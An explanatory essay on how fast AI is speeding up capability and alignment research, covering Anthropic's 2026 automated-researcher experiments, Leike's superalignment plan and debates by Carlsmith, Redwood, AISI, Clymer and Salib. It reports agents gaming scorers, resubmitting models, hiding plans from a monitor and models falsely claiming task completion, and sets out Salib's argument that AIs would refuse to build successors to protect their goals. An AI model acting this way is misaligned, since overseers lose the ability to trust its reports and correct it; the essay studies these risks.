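Cotra starts by estimating how much AI must already be helping researchers. Training compute has not grown any faster than before, so better algorithms must account for all of the faster progress. If algorithms used to provide half of all progress, they must now improve three times as fast to double the overall pace. If they provided two thirds, they must improve 2.5 times as fast. She uses a range of two to three to allow for doubt about the size of the speed-up and AI's share in it.

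Cotra also assumes that labour and compute for experiments matter about equally, so the speed-up in labour has to be the square of the speed-up in algorithms. This gives a factor of four to nine. Faster progress uses up easy ideas sooner, so AI has to help more and more to maintain the new pace, which raises her estimate to roughly 10.

Cotra means that researchers work as if they had ten days for every calendar day, which would speed up research far more than having ten times the staff. With Forethought's exponent of 0.6 for parallel work, a company would need about 46 times as many researchers to match that speedup.

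Cotra notes that her estimate of 10 is surprisingly close to the 12 that Anthropic's staff report. The agreement means little, because the polls are so weak and her own figure could easily be off by a factor of two. Her first step, that labour must have sped up much more than overall progress, is more convincing because it holds whenever compute matters and is not growing any faster.

The evidence that the speed-up is compounding is weaker. METR compared the average rate before October 2025 with the average rate since then, which on a graph gives a line that bends once and then continues straight. If the speed-up were compounding, the line would keep getting steeper. METR saw some signs of this, and official estimates of the speed-up rose from at least 1.5 to 1.9 in about six weeks. But part of that rise came from adding unreleased models to the data, and all of these estimates are well inside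 METR's margin of error.

Cotra's assumptions show how much the conclusion depends on the distance left to cover. Suppose the pace starts at twice the old one and rises by a fixed percentage each month. The last column gives the speed-up in research labour required to reach the final pace, ignoring the extra effort needed as ideas get harder to find.

| Distance to superintelligence, in years of progress at the old pace | Time needed if the pace stays at 2× | Final pace needed to arrive within a year | Speed-up in labour at that pace |
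|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 18 months | 4.3× | 35 to 57× |
| 6 | 3 years | 13× | 390 to 670× |
| 10 | 5 years | 29× | 1,800 to 3,200× |

If the distance is three years, reaching a speed-up of 12 would take about two more doublings. Staff reported one such doubling in a few months, so the forecast would not be absurd. If the distance is six years, the speed-up would have to double every two months or so, which is faster than even the polls suggest. Nobody knows which distance in the table is right, and today's AIs are still short of AGI. The table also shows that a twofold speed-up could bring superintelligence in a few years without any compounding.

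Benjamin Todd, quoted by thezvi, got a slightly slower timeline by extending the trend in Anthropic's automation figures. In his extrapolation, Claude would lead the company's internal research by mid-2027 and might almost fully automate it by the end of that year. This assumes that the remaining tasks are about as easy to hand over as the first quarter of tasks were. If companies automate the easiest work first, the trend should slow, and the last tasks may be the ones that need research judgement.

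Forecasters who expected slower progress have had to adjust. According to thezvi, Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, and METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration either. Their doubts were reasonable, since diminishing returns and the dependence on compute should make it hard to double the pace of research. Both obstacles also make a second doubling hard. On Cotra's assumptions, going from twice the old pace to four times would take a labour speed-up of about 30 to 49 times, again before allowing for ideas becoming harder to find.

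AI researchers were divided about how much AI would speed up AI research before the acceleration began. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers from AI companies and universities in August and September 2025. Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent AI risks. The interviewees broadly agreed that AI agents would get better at coding, then mathematics and eventually AI development, gradually turning from assistants into autonomous developers.

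Academics were more sceptical than researchers at the leading companies that explosive growth would follow. The company researchers may have known more because they could see internal results, or they may have been too impressed by their own field. METR's access was supposed to help outsiders decide between these explanations, but most of the best evidence was redacted, so academics still have to take the companies' accounts of their progress largely on trust.

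## What have AI systems achieved in alignment research so far?

The acceleration METR measured at Anthropic is in making models more capable. For alignment research, the clearest evidence comes from two experiments Anthropic published in April and August 2026. In both, teams of AI agents raised a score further than human researchers did, within days and at low cost. But people chose the problems and built the tests, and there is much less evidence that AIs can do that work.

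### Leike's plan and what OpenAI did with it

In March 2022 Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, proposed a "minimal viable product" for alignment on his blog, *Musings on the Alignment Problem*. People would build an AI just capable and aligned enough to help align its successor, rather than work out how to align a superintelligence themselves. This AI would not need to be smarter than the best human experts, because it could work faster and try more ideas at once. Leike also thought that judging an alignment idea was easier than coming up with one, so people could pick the best of a hundred or a million suggestions. He admitted that a very similar system might speed up AI progress more than alignment.

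OpenAI adopted the plan in July 2023, when it announced in *Introducing Superalignment* a team to build "a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher" and solve the core technical problems within four years. Leike and chief scientist Ilya Sutskever would lead the team, and OpenAI promised them 20% of the computing power it had secured by then. The team would use AI to help people judge work too difficult to judge alone, and search models for bad behaviour and its internal causes. It would also deliberately train misaligned models to see whether its tests caught them.

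Leike's remark about thousands of years of work a week, which was an aim rather than a forecast, comes from an interview that month with Daniel Filan (2023), *Superalignment with Jan Leike*. He considered a fast takeoff reasonably likely, and said that automated researchers working at that rate would be a good way to keep up with one. He also said that AI would have to do 99% or 99.9% of the tasks, which could multiply research output by 100 or 1,000. For a team of 25, multiplying output by 1,000 would give about 480 person-years of work a week, which is still short of thousands.

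Leike argued that automation equally useful to alignment and capabilities researchers would benefit alignment more, because far fewer people worked on alignment. That advantage shrinks once AIs do the work, because the amount of research then depends on how many chips each field gets.

Leike's own team at OpenAI had trouble getting chips. He wrote publicly that it had sometimes been "struggling for compute". *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites half a dozen unnamed sources who said that the team never received anything close to the promised share and that OpenAI's leadership repeatedly turned down its requests for more. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions. It disbanded the team in May 2024, when Sutskever and Leike left, and reassigned the remaining staff of about 25.

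Before OpenAI's Superalignment team closed, it published experiments in which a weaker AI model supervised a stronger one. In 2026, Jan Leike, who had co-led the team and was by then at Anthropic, returned to that problem, this time using AI agents to do the research.

### A weak teacher and a strong student

People supervising a superintelligence would have to teach something smarter than themselves. Researchers can study a small version of this problem by replacing the people with a weak AI model. The weak model labels training examples, some of them incorrectly, and a stronger model learns from those labels. A good training method gets the stronger model to perform nearly as well as if every label had been correct.

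Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave this problem to nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6. The score was the "performance gap recovered", or PGR:

PGR = (student's performance − teacher's performance) / (student's performance with correct labels − teacher's performance)

Suppose the teacher gets 60% of answers right. If the student would get 80% after learning from correct labels but gets 70% after learning from the teacher's labels, the PGR is 0.5.

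The teacher had half a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), and the student had 4 billion. Their main task was to predict which of two chatbot answers people would prefer. Two of the human researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, after a combined 800 hours of work. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* puts the cost at about $18,000, or $22 per hour of agent work.

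Each agent worked separately but shared its findings and code with the others. The agents did better planning their own work than following a fixed sequence of steps. They also did much better when each began with a different, loosely worded research direction. Without one, they soon converged on a few ideas. One of their more unusual methods reached 0.75 by keeping only the half of the examples whose labels best fitted the way the stronger model already represented them.

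The comparison with humans is uneven. The two researchers were tuning existing methods, while the agents could invent new ones and submit answers for scoring as often as they liked. That let the agents optimise against the test. Some trained the same method from many random starting points and kept the luckiest result. Agents also changed one test answer at a time and watched the score to learn which answers were right.

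On two other tasks, the agents found ways to avoid solving the problem. In mathematics, they noticed that the most common answer was often correct. In coding, they ran the programs they were supposed to judge. Wen and colleagues had worked hard to prevent such tricks but had not predicted any of these. Limiting submissions stopped the abuse of the scoring system only when the limit was extremely strict, at around ten submissions for hundreds of hours of work.

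The best method also worked on the mathematics and coding data, while another worked on mathematics but failed on coding. One method had scored 0.78, but when the researchers tried it on Claude Sonnet 4 using Anthropic's production systems, performance rose by only half a point, which is too little to distinguish from noise. They suspect they failed to draw out what the model knew, because they tried only one simple way of asking it. Nobody has shown that the gains on two small models carry over to a commercial one.

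### Ten known ways to misbehave

Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark wrote in the newsletter Import AI (2026) that people's only meaningful role in the April work was to propose research directions. The August experiment tested whether agents still needed people to propose them.

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, chose ten faults in AI models that existing benchmarks can measure. The faults are giving in to a user's false belief, complying with disguised harmful requests, obeying instructions hidden in a document, seeking power, lying under pressure, making claims that the model's sources don't support, letting stereotypes affect what the model writes, revealing private information, exploiting a flawed measure of success, and sounding certain when the model should not.

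For each fault, four agents first surveyed the published research. Five others, running on Claude Opus 4.8, then looked for a way to train the fault out of a small open model. Each agent proposed a method, including the training data, and wrote it up as a short paper before seeing any results. Once an AI monitor had approved the code, the agent trained the model for about 30 minutes on one processor, and a separate program scored the model. The agents repeated this for up to 48 hours and could see and build on one another's results.

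The score on each benchmark showed what share of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result the method had closed. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares over three to five benchmarks. If a method closed 10%, 20% and 40% of the gap on three benchmarks, its overall score was 20%. If it brought no improvement on one of the benchmarks, its overall score was zero, so an agent could not succeed by doing very well on one test and ignoring the rest.

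Most of the methods were variations on published ones. Of those meant to reduce the habit of agreeing with users, 98% trained the model on better answers that it had generated itself. Of those meant to reduce power seeking, 95% trained the model to prefer the better of two answers. The agents were not allowed to copy behaviour from a more capable model, so any improvement had to come from the model they were given.

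For every fault, the top method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The gains held on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large, and in almost all simulated conversations that another AI wrote to provoke the fault. The one fault with a detailed breakdown, agreeing with users, was still far from fixed, as two full runs closed 23% and 29% of the gap.

Some of the improvement may have come with a loss of other abilities. In the blog version of the study, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, the models' scores for following precise instructions fell for all ten faults, and by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. These methods passed the check for lost ability because it used a few hundred questions per test and could reliably detect only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points.

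### Against 28 researchers

For seven of the ten faults, Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 people who had an average of two and a half years in AI safety. Each person had up to eight hours to develop an idea, and the team then implemented it and scored it in the same way. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven faults, which took the agents 6.4 hours on average. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, while the participants earned $150 an hour.

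Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison, because the people never saw how their ideas scored and could not improve them. That matters a great deal because an idea scores zero if it fails on one benchmark. On three of the seven faults, no human idea scored above zero without harming the model's other abilities too much. The agents' result was also the best of about 150 attempts, and the best of many noisy scores is usually partly luck. A fairer contest would give people the same 48 hours, processors and feedback as the agents.

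In another test, the agents began 30 runs with a human idea and 30 without one. The two sets of runs went about equally well, which suggests that the agents did not need a person to propose a method. Assigned directions had helped the April agents, but those directions were vague and mainly kept the agents from all trying the same thing. In August, every agent could already draw on a survey of the field.

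The August study also included an early test of Leike's plan for a weaker AI to help align a stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8, which scored two points higher on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Sonnet 5 made more than 50 attempts over about 60 hours. Its best data set, with only 2,400 examples, brought the unfinished model to 65% on an audit of all ten faults. The released Opus 4.8 scored 72% after Anthropic's full alignment training. But Sonnet 5 was optimising for this audit, while Anthropic's training has to cover far more than ten faults. The unfinished model had already received some alignment training, and nobody tested whether the improvement would survive further training on other tasks.

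Some of the August agents cheated too. The monitors flagged 39 of 1,601 methods. In 26 of these, an agent resubmitted an unchanged model in the hope of a luckier score, which one agent called "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". Other agents imitated the benchmarks in their training data or tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the reviewer. None of the flagged methods became a reported result. Claude Opus 4.8, the same model that the agents ran on, confirmed the cheating, and Chen and colleagues note that the agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

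### From a test score to a judgement call

In both experiments, the agents got a numerical score within hours that showed whether an idea had worked. Much of alignment research has no such score. *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?* (Africa, 2026) ranks kinds of alignment work by how hard they are to automate. Its main criteria include how easily results can be checked, how clear the instructions are, how fast feedback arrives, how much training data exists and how many subjects a task combines. Carrying out a well-specified experiment is at the easy end, followed by open-ended work with known methods, then turning a vague worry into a precise question, and finally deciding what the field should work on.

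Some evidence also covers open-ended work, though it concerns AI research in general. Chan and colleagues cite an automated system that came up with research ideas, ran experiments and wrote a paper that passed peer review at a workshop of a leading conference. They also report that GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks that experienced people can complete in hours or days.

The hardest judgement in Leike's plan is whether the next model is safe enough to build on. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) describes a programme in which each generation of AI helps to align the next. At every step, the programme must estimate the probability that the new model is not scheming (hiding goals of its own), and no benchmark can give the correct answer in advance.

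| Kind of alignment work | How to check a result | What AIs have done |
|---|---|---|
| Raising a score on a fixed test | Run the test | April: 0.97, against 0.23 for people. August: gains on all ten faults |
| Finding methods that work elsewhere too | Try new data, situations and larger models | April: mixed, with no clear gain on Claude Sonnet 4. August: gains on all ten unseen benchmarks |
| Answering an open research question | Ask experts to read the work | An automated system's paper on AI research passed peer review at a workshop |
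| Deciding what a test should measure | Argue about it, and watch for failures the test missed | People did this in both experiments |
| Judging whether a stronger model is safe | Perhaps no reliable check before it is in use | Neither experiment attempted it |

People's work in the August experiment mattered more than the hours spent on it might suggest. They read about 25 examples and 25 model answers from each benchmark before accepting it, and they chose several benchmarks for each fault. When the agents had only one benchmark, their methods did not generalise. So when the methods did succeed on unseen tests, it was partly because people had already decided what counted as, say, deception, and had found several ways to measure it.

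Africa thinks this sort of decision is now the bottleneck in most alignment research. Three of the five research agendas he looked at explicitly lacked the right precise questions. In March 2026 he expected AI, as a brainstorming partner, to make such work perhaps twice as productive, with no dramatic change within 18 months. He admits the evidence is thin.

Progress on easily checked problems could still help with those that are hard to check. Wen and colleagues argue that a general solution to weak-to-strong supervision would let people train AIs on research that nobody can score directly. *Can we safely automate alignment research?* similarly proposes that AIs first do a huge amount of the more easily tested research, and that people then use the results to automate conceptual work safely. Neither experiment has reached the point where people could begin using its results this way.

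### How much faster does alignment research go?

The results suggest that AI agents can greatly speed up one kind of work, which is fixing a known fault when a good test exists and each attempt takes minutes or hours. Neither experiment measured how large the speed-up was, because no human team worked towards the same score under the same conditions. For a rough comparison, the August agents tried about 150 methods per fault in at most two days. If a researcher needed a working day for each method, 150 would take about seven months, or roughly 100 times as long. This estimate only compares the rate of attempts, and many of the agents' attempts were small changes to the same idea.

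The advantage would shrink for faults that appear only when an AI works on its own for days. If each experiment took three days instead of half an hour, five agents, each running one experiment at a time, would need 90 days to test 150 methods. A human team with the same processors would also spend most of its time waiting for results. Chen and colleagues worry that such delays may make alignment improve more slowly than capability, for which feedback is easier to get.

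How much AI speeds up alignment research as a whole depends on how much of that research resembles the August experiment. Suppose half of it does and becomes 100 times as fast, while the other half becomes twice as fast, as Africa guesses it might for work on precise questions. By Amdahl's law, the whole would go about four times as fast, so a year of alignment research would take three months. That would help a great deal, but Leike's plan called for at least a hundredfold gain.

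## Could fast alignment research finish in time, and could it be trusted?

AI agents can already fix some known faults in AI models quickly. But AI is speeding up capability research too, so a good alignment method could still arrive after the system it was meant for. Another danger is that the research finishes in time but everyone accepts results that are wrong.

### Two loops with one workforce

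The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *AI for AI safety*, describes two feedback loops that compete for the same AI labour. In the capability loop, better AI builds better AI. In the safety loop, people have AIs they can already use safely work on making more capable ones safe. Much of this work is alignment research, but AIs could also forecast risks, protect computer systems from rogue AIs, or help governments check that everyone is keeping to an agreement. The safety loop can therefore succeed by outpacing the capability loop or by slowing it down.

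If AIs speed up capability research while alignment research still has to wait for people, Carlsmith expects disaster, unless alignment turns out to be fairly easy or developers hold back for a long time. He wants to use a "sweet spot" in which AIs are capable enough to improve safety radically but, given the precautions people take, cannot disempower humanity. A human-level research period devoted to safety would be one version of this. He isn't sure that a sweet spot exists. AIs might become dangerous before they become useful enough, or they might improve so fast that people get little benefit from the sweet spot.

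### Which research gets faster first?

One forecast compared five fields of safety research with five fields of capability research to predict which would first become ten times as fast as today because of AI. It scored each field from 1 to 10 on seven factors, such as how clear the feedback is and how much the work depends on new insight. Capability fields averaged 6.45 and safety fields 5.21, so most capability fields should speed up first. The earliest were expected to be the software tools built around models and the efficiency of training and running them, and the last was expected to be alignment theory, which scored 4.04.

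Capability researchers can usually see whether a benchmark score went up or a training run got cheaper. Companies also have more money to gain from automating capability research than safety research. Safety research has fewer such measures, though the 2026 experiments showed that agents make fast progress once people have found a way to score a fault.

The two most heavily weighted factors in the forecast nearly cancel out. Capability fields score far higher for clear feedback (an average of 7.5 against 3.4), but safety fields score far higher for not depending on computing power (8.1 against 4.5). Most of the remaining gap comes from three smaller factors: capability research needs less original insight, companies are more eager to automate it, and misaligned AIs would have less reason to sabotage it. The weight on computing power would have to more than double to put safety fields ahead.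 The forecast took about a week and combined the author's own judgements with scores from chatbots, so it is better evidence of the gap's direction than of its size.

Computing power could matter more than the forecast assumes, because after full automation there would be plenty of thinking but few chips for experiments. In *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, Redwood Research expects the extra thinking to help alignment work more than capability work.

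Capability research may also lose some of its clear feedback. If an AI succeeds at almost every week-long task, researchers can tell whether a change improved it only by setting longer tasks and waiting for the results, or by finding a quicker test that predicts those results. Some alignment experiments would still take only minutes or hours.

### Twenty times against five

Alignment research could become much faster and still fall further behind if AI speeds up capability research more. Suppose AI makes capability research 20 times as fast as today and alignment research 5 times as fast. An alignment problem that would take ten years at today's pace would then take two, but in those two years capability research would make 40 years of progress at today's pace. Without help from AI, it would have made only ten years of progress before researchers solved the problem.

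How much this matters depends on how far away superintelligence is. Suppose it is six years away at today's pace of progress, one of the distances used earlier to test Cotra's forecast. The last column of the table shows how long developers would have to stop capability work for the alignment problem to be solved first. All the speeds are invented.

| Speed of capability research | Speed of alignment research | Time to superintelligence without a pause | Time to solve the alignment problem | Pause required |
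|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1× | 1× | 6 years | 10 years | 4 years |
| 20× | 5× | 3.6 months | 2 years | about 20 months |
| 20× | 20× | 3.6 months | 6 months | about 2.4 months |
| 12× | 20× | 6 months | 6 months | none |

If superintelligence is six years away at today's pace and alignment is ten, developers would have to pause for four years. Speeding up work on superintelligence 20-fold and alignment only fivefold would shorten the pause to about 20 months, because alignment would take two years instead of ten. But if superintelligence is also ten years away, the same speed-up would create the need for a pause. At today's pace, both projects would finish together. With the speed-up, superintelligence would take six months and alignment two years, so developers would have to pause for 18 months.

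The last row shows what a developer could do by reassigning its AIs. An AI that already knows both fields can switch from capability research to alignment at once, while a human researcher would have to learn a new field. With Forethought's exponent of 0.6 for parallel work, making alignment research four times as fast takes about ten times as many AIs. Raising safety's share of research compute from 6%, roughly Anthropic's figure for one week in July, to 60% would speed up alignment research from 5 to about 20 times today's pace and slow capability research from 20 to about 12 times today's pace.

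This calculation is optimistic about alignment because it assumes that both fields turn compute into progress in the same way, and that the extra AIs are good at alignment research. If they lack the judgement to pick useful problems, having ten times as many would produce more papers but little progress.

### What a halt would change

If capability work stops at the start of the two years, solving alignment still takes two years. But the strongest AI at the end is the same one that existed at the start, so researchers can study the system they are worried about instead of guessing what a system 40 years more advanced would be like.

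A halt would also limit the safety loop, which speeds up partly by using better AIs. Carlsmith points out that if safety depends mainly on holding capability back, alignment researchers have to do without those better AIs too. In the example, their research would stay at about five times today's pace.

How much alignment research a halt allows depends on when it comes. Two years without capability progress allow two years' worth of alignment research if AIs cannot yet help, and ten years' worth if AIs make the research five times as fast. Carlsmith therefore sees a case for saving restraint, if it is limited, for the sweet spot. But he also gives reasons to start earlier. Practice with small pauses could make a large one easier, and people are right to be sceptical of a developer that races ahead while promising to stop at the last second.

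Redwood Research thinks much less time might be enough. Its plan is to hand over almost all the work, including the alignment of later systems, to AIs only slightly more capable than the job requires. Redwood guesses that if those AIs start out sufficiently aligned, wise and competent, they have a better than 90% chance of managing the risks with a small or moderate lead over outside threats, such as one month. AIs about as capable as top human experts might think more than 30 times as fast as people, so each could do at least two and a half years of thinking in that month. They could also try to gain more time.

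The 90% guess assumes that developers have already got the AIs off to a good start, which may be the hardest part. Redwood says that a rushed handover would be hugely risky, and that keeping later systems aligned could take ten times as much effort as making them more capable. It would prefer to get more time first.

### A convincing assessment that is wrong

Even with plenty of time, alignment research by AIs could persuade people that a dangerous system is safe. *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, a paper by four researchers at the UK government's AI Security Institute, makes this argument. It assumes that the AIs doing the research are not scheming, so nobody is trying to sabotage the work.

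In one proposed step-by-step programme, people put a new generation of AI to work only after an "overall safety assessment" that estimates how likely the AI is to be scheming. The estimate has to be low and calibrated, meaning that about one in a hundred of the models given a 1% chance of scheming really are scheming.

Such an assessment includes some of what the Institute's researchers call "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks". A task is fuzzy if it has no clear standard for a right answer. Spotting a bus in a photograph is fuzzy, but people do it reliably. A fuzzy task becomes hard to supervise if people also make systematic errors in judging it. Nineteenth-century physicists, for example, widely believed that light travelled through an invisible "aether", although they had no good evidence for one.

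Alignment has many tasks of this kind because researchers cannot safely test what they most want to know, which is whether a powerful AI would do serious harm if it had the chance. They have to use substitutes, such as honesty tests or experiments on weaker models, and then judge how well the results apply to the powerful one.

Training AIs on human approval makes their alignment research harder to check, because it rewards work that looks right to people, and the errors that remain tend to be the ones people miss. AIs also make mistakes that a human colleague probably wouldn't. For example, an agent might save a test for scheming in a file with "scheming test" in its name, which would reveal the test's purpose to the model taking it. Reviewers would also have far more work to check than they do now, and some arguments about superintelligence might be too hard for any human to follow.

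Current models already make such errors. In their developers' tests, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45% of impossible coding tasks, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have completed such a task 29% of the time. Those errors are fairly easy to catch, but the Institute's researchers worry about similar behaviour in work that people cannot check as easily.

In most sciences, researchers correct bad judgements by trying again. Physicists eventually abandoned the aether after experiments and a better theory, and the mistake harmed nobody. In alignment, an over-optimistic assessment could lead a developer to deploy a misaligned AI before anyone finds the mistake.

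### Ten papers and one assumption

An assessment can also be wrong even if every paper behind it is sound. The Institute's researchers imagine ten papers that each give evidence that a new model isn't scheming. Together they look very reassuring, but they might all rely on the same theory of how AI agents behave.

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the model is as likely to be scheming as not, and each of ten papers reports a test that an honest model always passes and a scheming one passes a third of the time. If the tests are independent, a scheming model has a 1 in 3^10, or 1 in 59,049, chance of passing all ten. After ten passes, the chance that the model is scheming is therefore about 1 in 59,000.

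Now suppose there is a 10% chance that the shared theory is wrong, in which case a scheming model would pass every test. A model that passed all ten would then have about a 1 in 11 chance of being scheming. A hundred more papers based on the same theory would barely change that. To lower the chance, someone would have to test the theory or find evidence that doesn't depend on it.

AI researchers may share more assumptions than human ones, because copies of a model have the same weights, training data and training process. In the August experiment, a survey of published research also gave every agent the same background. Human researchers share blind spots too, and much of the Institute's argument applies to them, but *Automated alignment is harder than you think* gives reasons to expect AI errors to be harder to find than human errors. It doesn't estimate how often an assessment would be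 badly wrong, or whether human researchers under the same deadline would do better.

The Institute's researchers see two possible remedies, neither of which is ready. One is to train AIs on tasks that people can check and rely on the skill carrying over to tasks that people can't check. But people would then have no direct way to measure whether it had carried over. The other is scalable oversight, which uses AI to help people judge difficult work, for example by breaking a question into easier parts. Some of the parts would still need judgement, and there is not yet a good method for combining answers whose errors are correlated.

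### The case that people can check enough

Carlsmith is more hopeful. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, he adopts Leike's modest target of a safe automated researcher at least as good as the best human experts. Building one can't be harder than aligning a superintelligence, because an aligned superintelligence would be such a researcher. He expects it to be much easier, because at this stage people would have to judge work about as good as their best colleagues' rather than the work of a superintelligence.

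People could judge whether to trust alignment research done by an AI by examining the research itself or the AI that produced it. If they know how the AI behaves on many tasks they can check, and have some idea of what happens inside it, they may have good reason to trust it on a task they can't check.

Carlsmith's optimism also depends on much of alignment research resembling ordinary science, where researchers run experiments, explain the results and test those explanations with more experiments. People have a good record of judging such work, but a much weaker one in what he calls conceptual research, such as philosophy, where they can only think and argue. He is cautiously optimistic that the first automated alignment researcher will not require major conceptual advances. Companies also have strong commercial reasons to get better at judging research done by AIs, since they face similar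 problems if they want AIs to cure cancer.

Carlsmith and the Institute's researchers are closest on the most important point, which is that a safety assessment is partly conceptual. Carlsmith accepts this because somebody has to combine many kinds of evidence into one judgement about risk. He would automate the experimental work first, to develop better methods for judging the rest.

The Institute's researchers propose a test that would suit this plan. One team prompts an agent to hide errors in research papers, and another team tries to find them with help from other agents. If the second team misses many errors, its checking methods are not good enough. If it finds them all, the result is encouraging, but real research could still contain kinds of error that nobody thought to plant.

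Misaligned AIs might do capability research properly while holding back or spoiling alignment research, making it slower and less reliable. Carlsmith thinks the first AIs capable of alignment research may not be scheming, and that researchers may be able to detect or prevent scheming. As a temporary last resort, developers could give AIs they don't trust only work that people can check thoroughly. He finds that option frightening and would rather slow down.

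### Letting trusted successors finish the job

People might not have to solve the whole alignment problem if they could build AIs trustworthy enough to solve the rest. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine*, a reply to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, considers a case with 10,000 AIs that match the most competent and trustworthy human researchers and work ten times as fast. In one year they would supply 100,000 researcher-years of raw labour, which they would use to align a slightly more capable successor. That successor would do the same for the next, so no generation would have to align a system far more intelligent than itself.

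In this version, people must be able to trust the first AIs with unlimited power. The essay also offers a less demanding version, in which the first AIs would only have to follow instructions reliably on research tasks that take a human expert about a year. People would ask them to build an AI that was equally reliable on two-year tasks, and so on. A weaker AI could test a stronger one on hard forecasting questions from the past while withholding the answers.

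Yudkowsky and Soares reply in their book that an AI of human ability could not solve alignment, and that one smart enough to solve it would be too dangerous to trust until alignment was solved. The essay answers that thousands of AIs, each reliable on one-year tasks, could together be smarter than any human genius. Several readers objected that the plan assumes what it needs to prove, that people can already trust the AIs it starts with. One noted that Claude still cheats on programming tasks that take an hour.

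The objection is strongest against the version in which the first AIs have unlimited power, because they would face temptations unlike anything in their training. If they only do research tasks similar to those they trained on, their good behaviour doesn't have to generalise as far. But building a trustworthy successor is an unusual research task, and if people can't tell a good result from a bad one, practice on other year-long tasks may not be enough.

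### Can each generation vouch for the next?

Joshua Clymer debated this with Yudkowsky in the comments on Clymer's post *How might we safely pass the buck to AI?* (2025). To illustrate his idea, Clymer imagined an AI that faithfully simulates Yudkowsky working on a problem for three months. Copies of it build and check an AI that simulates six months of his work, which then builds one that simulates twelve months, and so on. After twelve doublings, the latest AI would simulate about a thousand years of his work.

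Yudkowsky compared this to people with an IQ of 60 controlling people with an IQ of 80, who control people with an IQ of 100, and so on up to 140. Clymer replied that the chain relies on passing trust along, not on control. The people at the beginning could not stop the AIs at the end from misbehaving, but they would have good reason to believe the AIs wouldn't.

A long series of AI generations stays trustworthy only if each step is very reliable. If each generation has a 99% chance of producing a trustworthy successor and nobody repairs failures, there is an 89% chance that twelve successors in a row will all be trustworthy. At 95% per generation, the chance falls to 54%. Clymer thinks the AIs could stop errors from building up by keeping their population diverse, so that different AIs go wrong in different ways and can correct one another. That would help with faults that only some of them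 have, but much less with the shared faults in the Institute's argument.

Yudkowsky's main objection concerns the start of the chain. If people cannot tell good alignment ideas from bad ones, an AI trained on their approval will learn to exploit their mistakes. Clymer would instead train the first AIs mostly on problems with known answers and expect their ability to carry over to other problems. The Institute's researchers considered the same remedy. In both cases, nobody can directly check whether the ability carries over to problems without known answers.

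Another commenter asked what a developer should do after catching an early AI scheming. Training it to stop might only teach it to hide its intentions better. One suggestion was to keep the detection method out of training and use it only as a test. The developer would discard any model that failed and train the next one differently. This puts less pressure on models to fool the test, but a developer that tries often enough may still end up with a scheming model that passes by luck.

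Each generation also has to assess more than its successor's honesty. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* points out that if the successor will do alignment research too, the assessment must cover whether anyone can judge that research well enough to assess the generation after it. An honest AI that overrated its own work could unintentionally make the next assessment unreliable.

If each of twelve generations needs a new three-month training run, the chain takes three years, not counting the assessments, compared with two years for the whole alignment problem in the earlier example. Fewer, larger steps would be quicker, but each generation would then have to assess a successor further beyond its own ability.

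## Would AGIs themselves choose to build stronger successors?

Each generation of AI can align the next only if it is willing to build systems that could outthink and replace it. Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, thinks AIs with goals of their own would usually refuse. If he is right, early AGIs would rather stay at about human level until they had solved alignment, for the same reasons some people want AI companies to wait.

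### The case for reluctance

Most writing on AI risk assumes that AGIs would choose to build stronger successors. The website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book argues that AIs able to improve themselves probably will, because being smarter helps with almost any goal (*Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*). Salib (2024) argues in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* that AIs may have reason not to, because a smarter successor might have different goals from the AI that built it and might even destroy that AI as a rival for resources.

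The argument needs four premises:

1. The AGI has goals, and it acts to protect them.
2. A stronger successor might have different goals.
3. The AGI does not know how to prevent this, because it has not solved alignment either.
4. The AGI understands all this before it builds the successor.

If all four are true, the AGI has a reason to wait. (Words like "want" and "fear" are shorthand here for how a goal-directed system would act. Salib's argument does not require an AI to feel anything.)

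The second premise relies on a known fault called goal misgeneralisation, in which an AI learns to pursue something that was only correlated with reward during training. In one experiment that Salib describes, researchers rewarded an AI for opening chests, each of which needed a key. There were always more chests than keys, so the AI learned to collect every key. When the researchers moved it to an environment with twice as many keys as chests, it still collected all the keys, though half were useless.

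An AGI could have the same problem with its successor, even if it trained the successor on the same reward. Salib imagines an AI that is rewarded for making paper clips and comes to value bending metal. Its successor finds that casting paper clips is faster and comes to value casting. The factory owner gets more paper clips, but the first AI would regard the successor as a failure.

### A plateau at human level?

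Salib thinks an AI's choice depends on the order in which it gains three abilities: recognising the risk, improving AI, and aligning the improved AI. An AI that could align successors before it could build them would have no reason to stop. But he expects alignment to come last, because most people can follow the argument that misaligned AI is dangerous, very few can advance AI research, and nobody has solved alignment. He therefore predicts that progress will level off for a time at roughly human ability, "at least if AIs have their way".

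When Salib first posted the paper in May 2023, AIs could explain the danger but were poor at AI research. Claude now leads about a quarter of Anthropic's AI research, so understanding the argument has evidently not been enough to stop an AI from doing this work. This makes the first premise look like the weakest, but it doesn't refute Salib, whose prediction concerns AIs that have goals to protect and some freedom to act on them.

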